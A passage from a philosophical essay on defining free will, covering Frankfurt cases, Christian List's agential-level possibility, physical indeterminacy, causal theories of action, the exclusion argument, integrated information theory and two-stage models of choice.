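Another option is to drop the requirement. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 argument was about moral responsibility, which many philosophers had thought required an ability to do otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to interfere. He will make Jones decide to do it only if it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons and does it, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black played no part in what he did, so Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

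Robert Kane and David Widerker developed the main reply, which concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. He might rely on some earlier sign, such as a twitch. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined it, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones might show no sign and still decide against the action at the last moment, so he had an alternative after all.

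The reply lets incompatibilists reject Frankfurt's conclusion, but it gives compatibilists no reason to do so, because they can accept both that Jones's decision was determined and that he is responsible for it. Alfred Mele and David Robb later tried to remove the sign. In their version, a process in the agent's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he reaches it on his own then. Philosophers disagree about whether this case is coherent.

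Daniel Dennett uses the example of Martin Luther to argue against the requirement that an agent could have done otherwise. When asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other, and we don't think he was disclaiming responsibility. Christian List thinks Luther did have an alternative, which he could have taken only by abandoning his values.

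Frankfurt's case does less damage to a definition that separates free will from responsibility, because the case concerns only responsibility. It also shows that agents can lack alternatives for different reasons. List suggests describing the agent's own state separately from the state of the environment. Black is part of the environment, and nothing in Jones's own state forced his decision, whereas the aversion in Lehrer's example is part of the agent's own state. A definition could therefore require that the agent's own state leave more than one decision open, and ignore people like Black who are waiting to interfere.

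### Possibility at the level of agency

In his 2012 paper, List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can, in view of certain facts", though speakers seldom mention the facts. In view of the available transport, we can travel from London to Paris by air, train or bus. In view of our finances, perhaps we can only take the bus. Kratzer imagines a judge asking whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher answering that he could not, given the whole situation, including all his dispositions. The philosopher has misunderstood the question, because the judge had only some aspects of the situation in mind.

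List thinks the facts relevant to what a person can do are those that our best theory of human agency would include. A history *h* assigns a state to every time. Each physical state *s* gives rise to one "agential state" σ(*s*), a coarser description of the agent and the surroundings in psychological and everyday terms. Many physical states can give rise to the same agential state, just as many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature. An act is "agentially possible" at a time if it occurs in some agential history that matches the actual one up to then.

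A small example shows how determinism and alternatives can coexist. Suppose that a man is at a bar and that the macrostate "at the bar" covers four microstates, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A deterministic rule *F* gives what happens next:

*F*(*a*) = *F*(*b*) = *F*(*c*) = tea, *F*(*d*) = beer

If the man is in microstate *b*, only tea can follow. If we hold fixed only that he is at the bar, both tea and beer can follow, because the macrostate includes microstates that lead to each. The rule is the same in both cases. The example gives no probability for tea because it doesn't specify how likely the four microstates are.

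List's definition holds the whole earlier agential history fixed, so every fork reduces the number of microstates consistent with that history. Once the man has ordered tea, only *a*, *b* and *c* remain. If his next choice rules out *c*, only *a* and *b* remain, and one more fork leaves a single microstate and no further choices. Four microstates therefore allow one person at most three forks. A real macrostate covers far more microstates, perhaps infinitely many, so this need not be a practical limit.

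### Which variables belong to the description

In the example, the macrostate specifies where the man is but not what he wants. If we add his desire to the macrostate, the result depends on how desires are related to the microstates.

| What we hold fixed | Microstates it covers | Orders that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The exact microstate *b* | *b* | tea |
| At the bar | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | tea or beer |
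| At the bar and wants tea, if people always order what they want | *a*, *b*, *c* | tea |
| At the bar and wants beer, if people always order what they want | *d* | beer |
| At the bar and wants tea, if this desire covers *a*, *b* and *d* | *a*, *b*, *d* | tea or beer |

If a person's desire determines what he orders, a description that includes the desire leaves only one option. If it doesn't, as in the last row, an alternative remains because the man sometimes orders beer while wanting tea. Almost anything has alternatives if we describe it vaguely enough. A chaotic pendulum whose upper arm is "somewhere left of centre" can move in many ways next. A compulsive drinker has two options if we leave out the compulsion, and the diner may have only one if we include his dislike of alcohol. If a definition refers to "the macrostate" without specifying which variables it records, we can therefore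 use it to reach any verdict we like.

List's rule is to use the variables of our best theories of agency. These include beliefs and desires, so he has to claim that a full psychological description still leaves several acts possible. He accepts that free will in his sense would not exist if psychology turned out to be deterministic, but he thinks this unlikely because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in behaviour, and theories of choice allow for people who act against their own preferences.

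This support is weaker than it seems, because the unexplained variation might come from unmeasured psychological variables. And if alternatives exist only because people sometimes act against everything they want and believe, they are not obviously worth having. The diner would have alternatives if he were liable to order whisky for no reason, but not if his tastes always settled his order. According to *Agency in Physics* (2020), if high-level variables such as values and memories are enough to account for behaviour, they form an ordinary closed causal description. If they aren't enough, any branching depends on the microscopic details they leave out.

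List's own account of how we explain actions contains a better rule. List says that such an explanation assumes that the agent has several options, evaluates them in light of her goals, and chooses on that basis. Identifying the options comes first, just as an economist works out what a shopper can afford without asking what she likes. This suggests holding fixed whatever limits the agent regardless of her preferences, such as her location, money and skills, but not the desires and reasons with which she chooses. Those are part of how she chooses, so if we held them fixed too, we would be asking what she could have chosen given everything that led to her choice.

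Lehrer's aversion is a difficult case for this rule because it resembles a desire. A plausible test is whether it would give way to a good reason. The diner would presumably drink whisky if somebody's life depended on it, but Lehrer could not touch the sweets even then, so his aversion counts as one of the limits. Kokko (2025), in *The Paradox of Freedom*, goes further and identifies the ability to do otherwise with responsiveness to reasons. The disadvantage is that this is closer to the conditional analysis than List wants to be. An incompatibilist will say that an option the agent's actual desires rule out was never really open. The rule does not refute that, but it makes clear which sense of "open" the definition uses, so that people can dispute that choice.

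### Objections to List

The most common objection is that alternatives at the agential level merely reflect our ignorance. The man at the bar is in some particular microstate, and if it is *b*, he is going to order tea. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies that this only restates that the world is deterministic at the physical level. Whether it is deterministic at another level depends on whether the states at that level fix later ones, and he thinks our best guide to what is real at a level is the best science of that level. We don't conclude that unemployment is unreal because it isn't a concept in quantum mechanics. He adds that there may be no fundamental level. It is at least consistent to imagine an endless series of levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic, in which case no single level would settle whether the world is deterministic.

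The reply shows that agential possibility is a legitimate notion, but not that it is the kind of possibility free will requires. Thyssen and Wenmackers (2020), in *Degrees of freedom*, accept List's formal result but still think the agent needs alternatives in the actual world. Once we specify the microstate completely, none remain. They also say that List does not explain how an agent could use the higher-level openness to act freely. They instead regard a deterministic world's starting conditions as partly the result of the free choices people make later, an idea they take from Carl Hoefer. This requires a view of time even more unusual than List's view of levels.

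List's *What's wrong with the consequence argument* claims that the argument makes a category mistake by mixing physical and agential descriptions. But in his own framework, each physical state fixes an agential state. If nobody has a choice about being in microstate *b*, and being in *b* necessarily leads to ordering tea, the inference rule Beta seems to imply that nobody has a choice about ordering tea. To avoid this, List has to say that "having a choice about" does not apply to microstates at all, which an incompatibilist is unlikely to accept. Gebharter's *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (2019) uses a simple probabilistic model to argue that assumptions List is already committed to imply that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level, a result List had said would refute him.

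Other critics have asked whether the human sciences need open alternatives. Gideon Rosen suggests that they might need only the options an agent imagines she has. List answers that decision theorists distinguish the options an agent considers from the larger set available to her. He is right about the distinction, but an option may count as available if she would get it by choosing it, so the conditional analysis is probably enough for decision theory.

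Mele and Gregg Caruso raise the luck objection to alternatives at the agential level too. List distinguishes having options from being random, and argues that a choice is the agent's own if she endorses it and her intention makes the difference to what she does. That answers the suggestion that she behaves like a coin. But suppose two people at the bar have the same desires, beliefs and intentions until one orders tea and the other beer. On List's view, only their microstates can account for the difference, not their psychology. Leaving desires out of the fixed description avoids this problem, because different desires can then explain the different orders.

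### Whether physics leaves the future open

Potter and colleagues think physics leaves alternatives open even when we hold the entire physical state fixed. Deterministic laws fix a single future only if the present state is perfectly exact. They argue, following Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin, that no physical state is. A typical real number has endless digits with no pattern and so contains infinite information, while a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount. They conclude that quantities like position have no definite value beyond some number of digits.

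In a chaotic system the missing digits soon matter. If the starting number for the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) were physically definite to only 15 decimals, the start would not determine the value after step fifty, so a failed forecast would no longer be due to the forecaster's ignorance. Potter and colleagues think brains are chaotic in this way. They also cite simulations of three black holes whose motion depends on differences smaller than the Planck length, which they take to be the smallest possible division of space.

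In their view, indefiniteness is everywhere and interactions constantly resolve it, with a large molecule in a cell undergoing about 10^14 collisions a second. They call this "pervasive indefiniteness" and compare the future to a picture out of focus instead of a set of forking paths. This differs from the more familiar view that an occasional quantum event interrupts a deterministic brain. They doubt that a single ion ever determines what somebody does, since neural systems are largely insensitive to individual firings.

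Physicists dispute several steps in this argument. Finite information does not by itself imply an open future, because a computer holds finite information and runs deterministically. The argument also depends on the missing digits appearing without anything determining them, which Del Santo and Gisin propose as an alternative interpretation of classical physics, not as an experimental result. Physicists also have not settled whether the Planck length is the smallest possible length.

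The quantum part of the case is also open to dispute. Potter and colleagues say that Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden variables, but it rules out only local ones. Thyssen and Wenmackers point out that the deterministic de Broglie–Bohm theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Potter and colleagues dismiss the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, because it does not explain why we experience only one. Its defenders reply that an observer in each branch would experience only one. Potter and colleagues also treat the "collapse" of a quantum state to a single outcome as a real event that destroys information, whereas many physicists hold that the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which preserves information, always applies. Potter and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the interpretation of quantum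 theory is far from settled.

Their claim that classical physics never established determinism is better supported. Thyssen and Wenmackers describe an example by John Norton, in which a point mass rests on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow it to stay there for ever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, and they give no probabilities for these outcomes. Physicists usually exclude such cases by adding a condition that guarantees a unique solution. The example is highly idealised, but it shows that determinism was partly an assumption.

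If Potter and colleagues are right, the premise of the consequence argument is false, and the diner has alternatives even given the complete physical past. The sleepwalker and the real pendulum would have them too, although classical mechanics appeared to fix the pendulum's motion. Potter and colleagues accept that this kind of openness is common, and conclude that the hard question is how an organism prevents all the other physically possible futures so that it does what it wants.

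## Specifying what must cause the action

Even if physics leaves many futures open, only one happens, and people who call an act free usually think the agent played some part in which one happens. Philosophers disagree about what that part is. On noncausal accounts, a free act needs no cause at all. On event-causal accounts, the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must cause it. On agent-causal accounts, the agent must cause it, and this causation must not be reducible to causation by any of these states.

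### Acts without causes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann have the most fully developed noncausal accounts. Both start from basic mental acts such as decisions. Ginet says such an act has an "actish phenomenal quality", meaning it seems to the person as if she is directly making it happen. McCann holds that a decision is by its nature something the person means to be doing.

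These positive conditions rule out the radioactive switch, which presumably feels nothing and intends nothing. But they are conditions for acting, not for acting freely. Ginet and McCann add only negative conditions for an act to be free. Both require that nothing determines the act, and Ginet also requires that nothing causes it and that the person is not under an irresistible compulsion. Their accounts therefore have the same weakness as a negative definition, because they don't describe the extra control that a free agent is supposed to have.

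Critics doubt that the positive part adequately explains even what it is to act. Ginet accepts that direct brain stimulation could produce an event with the right feeling in someone who had no relevant desire or intention. That person hardly seems to be in control. McCann holds that a decision's activeness is a basic feature that nothing else explains. He may be right, but then we could not tell from any description of a person's brain, desires and circumstances whether the feature was present.

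Acting for a reason is also hard to explain without causes. In an example adapted from Ginet, a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. She wants the glasses, and she also wants to wake him for company. She goes in. On Ginet's account, she goes in for the glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends her entering to satisfy that desire. But suppose that, of the two desires, only the desire for company caused her to go in. Philosophers who think that reasons are causes would say that she went in for the company, whatever she intended, and they seem to be right.

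### Mental states as causes

The usual alternative is the causal theory of action, which Buckareff (2025) sets out in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. On this theory, something a person does is an intentional action if and only if mental states that make sense of it cause it in the right way. The diner orders lemonade because he dislikes alcohol and believes that lemonade contains none, and the dislike and the belief cause him to order it.

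The theory needs the words "in the right way" because of cases like Donald Davidson's climber. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement that satisfies the desire, but he does not let go on purpose. Most defenders of the theory now require an intention that guides and sustains the movement as well as starting it.

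That seems to deal with the climber, but it is less clear that it deals with Christopher Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who works out what a person intends and decides to produce the matching motor impulses. The movements fit the intention, but only because the neurophysiologist wants them to. Buckareff argues that when the causal chain runs through another agent's decision, the person is not exercising agency at all. So an event-causal definition has to restrict both the mental state that starts the chain and the route from that state to the movement.

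Another objection is that if beliefs and desires are the only causes of an action, the agent seems to be just the place where the causing happens. Laura Ekstrom answers that an agent *is* her considered preferences and beliefs, together with the faculty that forms them by reflection, so when they cause a decision, she causes it. This answer is probably good enough for a definition, provided that the definition specifies which mental states count as the agent's own. It must do so because Lehrer's pathological aversion to red sweets is also a mental state, and it causes him to leave them in the bowl.

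### The agent as a cause

Agent-causal libertarians think an answer like Ekstrom's leaves out what matters. They treat the agent as a substance, meaning a thing that persists through time. Earlier events can cause an event, but nothing causes a substance, although things cause changes in it. The causal chain behind a free decision can therefore start with the agent. In Timothy O'Connor's version, a free decision consists in the agent's causing herself to have a certain intention.

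Many philosophers find this kind of causation mysterious. On the common view, to say that water dissolves sugar just means that events involving the water do. Some agent-causalists reply that all causation is by substances, or that substances and events both cause things and neither does so without the other. Agents would then not be a special case. But if every substance has this power, the atom in the radioactive switch may also be an undetermined source of what it does, and the definition would need something else to distinguish the diner from the atom.

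It also isn't clear how an agent's desires explain her decision if only she causes it. O'Connor says that a desire explains a decision if the agent causes an intention to satisfy that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to explaining why lightning started a fire by mentioning that the brush was dry. The dryness is a good explanation only if it helped cause the fire, and it seems that a desire should have to meet the same condition.

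Randolph Clarke therefore lets both the agent and her reasons cause the decision. In the encyclopedia's example, Leo is deciding whether to lie. His reasons for telling the truth cause his decision to tell it, without making that decision inevitable. By a law of nature, they cause it only if Leo himself also causes it. This gives reasons a proper role, but the luck objection applies to Leo's causing the decision as much as to an ordinary undetermined decision. It is also hard to see what observation would distinguish Leo from someone whose reasons cause decisions with the same probabilities but who contributes nothing extra. This form of agent causation does not meet the requirement that a full description of the system should settle whether it is free.

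### Causes as difference-makers

Anyone who requires mental states to cause a free act also has to specify what causing is. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, distinguish two ideas. In one, a cause produces its effect through some force or power, as when one billiard ball pushes another. In the other, a cause makes a difference to its effect. On this view, C causes E if and only if two counterfactuals are true:

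- If C were to occur, E would occur.
- If C were not to occur, E would not occur.

Suppose a flask of boiling water breaks under the pressure. The exact motion of all the molecules was sufficient to break it. But if the molecules had moved slightly differently, the water would still have boiled and the flask would still have broken. If the water had not boiled, the flask would have stayed whole. The difference-making cause is therefore the boiling, not the exact motion of the molecules.

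Similarly, microstates *a*, *b* and *c* lead the man at the bar to order tea, and *d* leads him to order beer. Suppose he is in *a*.

| Candidate cause | What he orders with it | What he orders without it | Difference-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in *a* | tea | tea, if he were in *b* or *c* instead | no |
| Wanting tea, if this covers *a*, *b* and *c* | tea | beer | yes |
| Wanting tea, if this covers *a*, *b* and *d* | tea in *a* and *b*, beer in *d* | tea | no |

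In the last row his desire does not control his order, yet this is the arrangement that left two orders possible with the desire held fixed. List's account of alternatives needs that kind of openness, but he also wants intentions to be difference-makers. The two are compatible only if the states in which people act against their intentions are unusual enough to exclude. His wording of the first counterfactual allows this, since it requires only that the person would act in the same way "in other similar circumstances".

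Experimenters look for causes by intervening on one thing and seeing whether another changes, which fits the difference-making idea. The philosopher James Woodward, whose theory of causation uses interventions, discusses a simplified version of an experiment on macaque monkeys. In it, the combined firing rate of neurons in a region involved in reaching corresponded closely to the goal the monkey intended to reach for. For a given combined rate, it made no difference how fast each neuron fired.

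John Campbell makes the same point with the term "control variable", which Adina Roskies defines as a parameter whose changes lead to systematic changes in other variables of interest. List quotes Campbell's claims that psychological variables are control variables for what people do, that physical states implement these psychological variables, and that there are no control variables for what people do at the physical level. List adds that giving people information and motives is usually a more effective way to influence them than acting directly on their brains.

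Campbell's last claim seems too strong. The combined firing rate in the monkey's brain is a physical quantity. "In *a*, *b* or *c*" is a physical description too, and it makes the same difference to the order as the desire for tea. Campbell might answer that we would have no reason to group these microstates together if we didn't know that the man wants tea in all of them. That may be so, but it shows only how we find the variable, not that the variable isn't physical.

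### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim used what is now called the exclusion argument to question whether mental states cause anything, and List and Menzies adapt it to free will. They think it underlies remarks like those of the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who wrote that events in his brain had chosen coffee over tea for him.

1. An act is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Any effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
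3. Mental states are not identical to physical states, but they supervene on them, which means that the physical state fixes the mental one.
4. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else causes it at that time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins happen to shoot the same victim at once.
5. Therefore no act is free.

Suppose that the man's desire causes his order and that the order is free. By premise 2, some physical state is also sufficient for the order. By premise 3, the desire is distinct from that state but depends on it, so the two are not like independent assassins. Premise 4 then implies that the desire causes nothing, which contradicts the supposition.

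The argument does not assume determinism, because premise 2 applies only to effects that have causes. List and Menzies also show that one can restate a version of it with high probabilities instead of sufficient causes. Libertarians therefore cannot avoid its conclusion just by pointing to quantum mechanics.

Kim himself rejected premise 3 and identified mental states with physical ones, which lets the desire keep its causal power. List and Menzies object that different brain states can realise the same mental state, as *a*, *b* and *c* do. They reject premise 4 instead. Being in *a* is sufficient for ordering tea, but the desire for tea makes the difference, so a sufficient physical cause and a mental cause can coexist. In cases like this, they add, the exclusion runs "downwards", and the desire prevents the microstate from being a difference-making cause.

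Someone who thinks that causes must produce their effects won't accept this. Kim relied on that idea to defend premise 4, and a pair of counterfactuals does not show that the desire produces anything. List and Menzies reply that scientists treat evidence of difference-making as evidence of causation, without also checking for production. This is a strong reason to use difference-making in a definition that somebody has to apply, though it does not prove that free will requires nothing more.

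Weslake raises the main objection from philosophers who accept difference-making in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*. To decide whether the microstate makes a difference, List and Menzies ask what would happen in the most similar situations without it. But the examples usually don't specify which situations those are, such as whether the man would have been in *b* or *d* if he had not been in *a*. If *d* was the nearest alternative, being in *a* did make the difference. Weslake thinks that our judgement about the desire and the microstate would be the same either way, so it cannot depend on which alternative is nearest.

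Requiring instead that every relevant alternative to the cause would have changed the effect is too strict, as Weslake shows. If a plant dies because nobody waters it, the lack of water killed it, even though flooding it would also have killed it. The leading interventionist theories, including Woodward's, require only that *some* alternative would have changed the effect. By that standard, being in *a* caused the man to order tea, because in *d* he would have ordered beer.

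Weslake concludes that the microstate and the desire both cause the order, but that the desire explains it better. Explaining the order by the desire gives more information about when the order would have been different, applies to more situations, and still works if the details change. Counting both as causes removes the "downwards" exclusion, but it also makes premise 4 false, and premise 1 needs only that mental states are among the causes. So the exclusion argument fails on either account of difference-making. People who say "my brain made me do it" may be right, but it doesn't follow that their desires played no part.

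Difference-making is too easy to satisfy on its own. Kroedel (2019) uses it to defend mental causation in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, but grants that it also yields non-mental higher-level causes that might seem problematic. A definition of free will must therefore require more than that some higher-level factor made a difference.

### Causal power for the whole organism

Some authors require more than a causal role for the agent's desires. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to show that the organism itself can be a cause, without assuming any power that biology cannot explain. They propose eight criteria, each of which a system can meet to varying degrees. The criteria are meant to ensure that the organism's causal role cannot be attributed to something else.

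| What might do the causing instead | Criteria against it |
|---|---|
| Events in the surroundings | thermodynamic autonomy, persistence, endogenous activity |
| One part of the organism | holistic integration |
| Its smallest physical constituents | low-level indeterminacy, multiple realisability, historicity |
| Its beliefs and desires, with the organism as a mere arena | agent-level normativity |

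A cell membrane or skin keeps most outside influences from directly affecting an organism, which uses energy to maintain itself. The organism is also active without any stimulus. In the human brain, task-specific activity is typically only 1 to 2 percent of the background activity in the relevant areas. An organism's parts are integrated, so none works alone. For example, when a bacterium swims towards food, a known chain of molecules connects its receptors to its flagellum, but the cell's metabolic state keeps adjusting what the chain does.

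Potter and Mitchell's argument about multiple realisability has the same structure as the example of the man at the bar. A neuron fires when its inputs pass a threshold, so replacing one pattern of input with another of the same kind does not change the outcome. They argue that the neuron responds to this kind of pattern because evolution and learning favoured the response, given what the pattern meant for the whole organism's survival. They call this historicity and agent-level normativity. They also argue that neurons do not have beliefs and that an intention does nothing by itself. The agent's having the intention is what matters causally, and they contend that this "just is agent causation". Potter's (2025) thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, expands on the idea that behaviour is mainly the product of what is meaningful to the organism.

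The account explains well how a desire comes to control behaviour, but it is less convincing as a description of something beyond event causation. "The agent's having an intention" sounds like a state of the agent, which is what event-causalists say the cause is. The requirement of low-level indeterminacy also looks unnecessary, since a deterministic rule governs the man at the bar, yet his desire still makes the difference between tea and beer.

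The criteria also don't distinguish the diner from the sleepwalker, who is equally alive, integrated and shaped by evolution. Potter and Mitchell would accept this, because they take agent causation to be necessary but not sufficient for free will. They suggest that free will also involves the capacity to reason about one's own reasons.

### Only what exists can cause

A more radical proposal comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) argues that if the theory is right, people have free will in the full sense and their neurons do not cause their decisions.

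The theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as existing for the person who has it and being a single whole, and looks for physical systems with corresponding features. Researchers would take a set of units, such as neurons, and find out how each state of the set affects the probabilities of its other states. They would then calculate how much of this causal power would disappear if they divided the set at its weakest point. The result, φ, measures how unified the set is. According to the theory, only the set with the highest φ among overlapping sets counts as existing for itself, and each conscious experience corresponds to the causal structure of such a set. Everything else, including bodies and rocks, exists only relative to conscious observers.

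The conclusion about free will needs a further principle, that only what exists for itself can properly cause. If somebody decides to raise a hand to ask a question, the causal process begins in the large set of neurons that corresponds to the experience of deciding, so the person causes the movement. If the hand goes up because of a burst of activity in the spinal cord during deep sleep, the source is not a large conscious whole, so the person does not cause the movement. Tononi and colleagues also require that the person conceives of alternatives, weighs reasons, decides, and carries out the decision. Driving along an empty road out of habit does not qualify, because the driver isn't considering any choice. They think it doesn't matter whether physics allows more than one outcome.

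If a sleepwalker is unconscious in the relevant way, this account separates the sleepwalker from the diner, which the eight biological criteria fail to do. It also has strange consequences. A rock that rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car does not, properly speaking, cause the damage. On this account, the event is "a case of dust causing dust", though there is no harm in ordinary talk about the rock as a cause. A computer made of 117 logic gates can simulate a four-gate circuit and do everything the circuit does. The four gates form a whole with a φ above zero, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero, so it doesn't exist for itself and can't properly cause anything. For the same reason, a chess program on an ordinary computer would not properly cause its moves, however well it played.

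A more serious difficulty is that the calculation begins with neurons, which supposedly do not exist in their own right when the person does. Tononi and colleagues reply that the neurons are only a starting point from which observers work out what really exists. That is consistent, but we would have to accept a whole theory of existence to reach a conclusion about causes. The theory also assumes, like premise 4 of the exclusion argument, that the neurons and the person cannot both be causes. Kim used this assumption to argue for the physical level, while Tononi and colleagues use it to argue for the person. Anyone who thinks that the microstate and the desire can both cause the order does not need to choose between them.

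### Writing the causal condition

The most promising condition for a checkable definition is that certain mental states of the agent make a difference to the act. "His mental states caused it" is still too vague, as the disputes about the man at the bar show.

The condition has to name both the mental state and the outcome it must cause. For the diner, the mental state should be whether he prefers drinks without alcohol, and the outcome should be whether the drink he orders contains alcohol. His annoyance with the waiter is also a mental state, but it should not control his order. His preference may make no difference to other outcomes, such as whether he orders lemonade or tonic water.

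The level of description can change what counts as the cause, even for the same person at the same moment. Weslake imagines that his intention to dial a phone number also makes his hand shake. If his intention were the same but his neural pattern slightly different, he would still dial, but his hand would not shake. On List and Menzies's test, both the intention and the neural pattern make a difference to the shaking, but only the intention makes a difference to the dialling.

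The definition also has to specify the intervention, including what would replace the cause. Replacing *a* with *b* leaves the tea order unchanged, but replacing it with *d* changes it. Without an intervention, we can easily mistake a good predictor for a cause. Tononi and colleagues describe two identical rows of dominoes that one event sets falling together. The fall of a domino in one row predicts the next fall in both rows, but if somebody held that domino up, only its own row would stop. An intervention on the diner's preference must likewise change only that preference directly. A drug that gave him a taste for whisky and also made him shout the first word on the menu would tell us little about the effect of his preference.

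Finally, the definition must specify a range of circumstances, because no preference controls an order in every situation. The bar may have run out of lemonade, or somebody may be threatening the diner with a gun. The full condition for the diner might be that, in any restaurant that serves both kinds of drink and where nobody threatens him, he would order alcohol if his preference were reversed and nothing else changed, and would not if only the microscopic details of his brain were different. This condition has an advantage over "he caused it himself" because it could turn out to be false. But a thermostat's set temperature meets a condition of the same form, since turning the dial changes when the heating comes on. Only the choice of variable separates the diner from the thermostat here, so the definition must also explain what a preference has that a dial setting lacks.

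## Specifying what randomness may do

A definition can require the diner's preference to control his order and still leave part of the decision to chance. Chance might determine whether tonic water occurs to him, how much the price bothers him that evening, or which of two equally good drinks he orders. An incompatibilist definition needs chance somewhere, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists disagree about where in the process leading to an action it must occur. Compatibilists don't need it, but they still have to decide how much chance a free agent's decisions can involve.

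Chance could help produce the options, disturb how the agent weighs them, make the final selection, or play no part. A calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose options come up at random, and each has a quality that measures how well it serves the agent's goals. All qualities between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The qualities of *k* options divide the interval from 0 to 1 into *k* + 1 gaps, which have the same length on average, so the best option averages *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 0.5 for one option and 0.9 for nine. The second-best of nine averages 0.8.

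| Where chance enters | How the agent chooses among nine options | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | takes the best from a fixed list that is just as varied | 0.9 |
| Producing the options | takes the best of nine random options | 0.9 |
| Weighing | mistakes the second-best for the best 20 percent of the time | 0.88 |
| Final selection, sometimes | picks at random 20 percent of the time | 0.82 |
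| Final selection, always | picks at random | 0.5 |

Randomness in the final selection lowers the average result the most, because a random pick averages only 0.5. An agent that picks at random 20% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, compared with 0.9 if it never does. Randomness in producing the options neither lowers nor raises the average. An agent with nine options does better than an agent with one because it has more to choose from, and a fixed list would work as well if it were equally varied.

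### Chance proposes, the agent selects

Philosophers call a theory a two-stage model if it limits chance to producing options. William James proposed an early version in 1884. In his example, both Divinity Avenue and Oxford Street come to mind as live possibilities for his walk home, and he then picks one. He asked his audience to imagine that he takes Divinity Avenue, and then that, with everything else the same, he takes Oxford Street. Information Philosopher, a website on the history of the problem, reprints the passage, in which James says that even the most ironclad determinist could not tell by looking which walk was the impossible one.

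The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work similarly, saying that ideas combined at random, partly outside consciousness, before he selected among them. Information Philosopher's *Two-Stage Models for Free Will* also lists Robert Kane, Alfred Mele and the biologist Martin Heisenberg among those who later proposed such models. Karl Popper said in a 1977 lecture at Darwin College that a choice may be a selection from a repertoire of random events without itself being random. In natural selection, too, mutations occur by chance, but which ones spread depends largely on how well they serve the organism.

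Daniel Dennett proposed a model of decision-making in his 1978 chapter "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want". When someone faces an important decision, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind. The person rejects some as irrelevant and reasons from the rest, and this reasoning explains the decision. Dennett was a compatibilist offering the model to his libertarian opponents. According to Information Philosopher's *What If?*, they largely ignored it, and Dennett himself had serious reservations about it.

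A two-stage model answers the argument that every act is either determined or random. Chance affects which options come up, so the distant past does not determine the act, and the agent selects among those options for reasons, so the act is not random.

The main objection is that the selection is determined again, because once the options are in the agent's mind, her character and reasons allow only one choice. Suppose Alice tells the truth whenever the thought of her trusting friend occurs to her, and lies whenever it doesn't. If God replayed her decision, as in the rollback case, she would tell the truth in some replays and lie in others, depending only on whether the thought occurred to her. She has no alternative when she selects. Alternatives are open only earlier, while she waits to see what comes to mind, and she has no control over that.

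Kane would not accept this as free will. He requires that a person be able to choose differently "given exactly the same prior deliberation and thought processes", and in a two-stage model the same thoughts always lead to the same choice.

A defender can reply that what the objection requires is not worth having. If Alice's selection could still go either way after she had considered everything, and nothing about her settled it, she would sometimes pick an option at random, and her choices would get worse, as in the fourth row of the table. Kane tried to avoid this result with his own account of effort while keeping the final choice open, but he had trouble explaining how the effort was free.

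Alice also has some influence over what comes to mind, because she can keep thinking. Suppose the thought of her friend has a 30 percent chance of occurring each time she goes over the question. If she decides after one pass, the thought affects her decision in 30 percent of replays. If she goes over the question five times, the thought has a 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent, chance of occurring at least once. A conscientious person's decisions therefore depend less on chance than a hasty person's.

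This seems a good answer to the luck objection, but it won't satisfy someone who accepts the consequence argument. Alice's conscientiousness has causes too, and reducing the influence of chance brings her decision closer to being determined. The two-stage model shows that an agent can be free despite some indeterminism, but not that indeterminism gives her any control she would otherwise lack.

### Choosing to be unpredictable

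Sometimes a person has good reason to leave the final selection to chance. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same time. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose the player who wants them to differ shows heads 70 percent of the time. An opponent who knows this always shows heads, and the player loses 70 percent of the rounds. If she instead shows heads and tails equally often and without a pattern, she loses half the rounds whatever the opponent does.

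A player who strictly alternates heads and tails plays each equally often but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. The volunteers in the BIG Bell Test switched digits 64 percent of the time, so an opponent who always guessed the opposite of their last digit would have won 64 percent of rounds.

The best strategy in this game involves a random final selection, which the table seemed to rule out. But here neither choice is better than the other, and only the pattern of play matters, which the player controls. She has a reason to use an even mix and would stop if that reason changed, for example if she learned that the opponent always shows tails.

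*Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (Neven, Read and Rees, 2021) gives the example of a child who loves vanilla ice cream and picks it every time. If somebody makes her choose by rolling a die, her behaviour becomes unpredictable, but she loses her agency because she no longer gets what she prefers. A definition could therefore allow chance to settle an outcome if the agent's own reasons favour leaving it to chance, or if the agent has no preference between the results, neither of which is true of the child.

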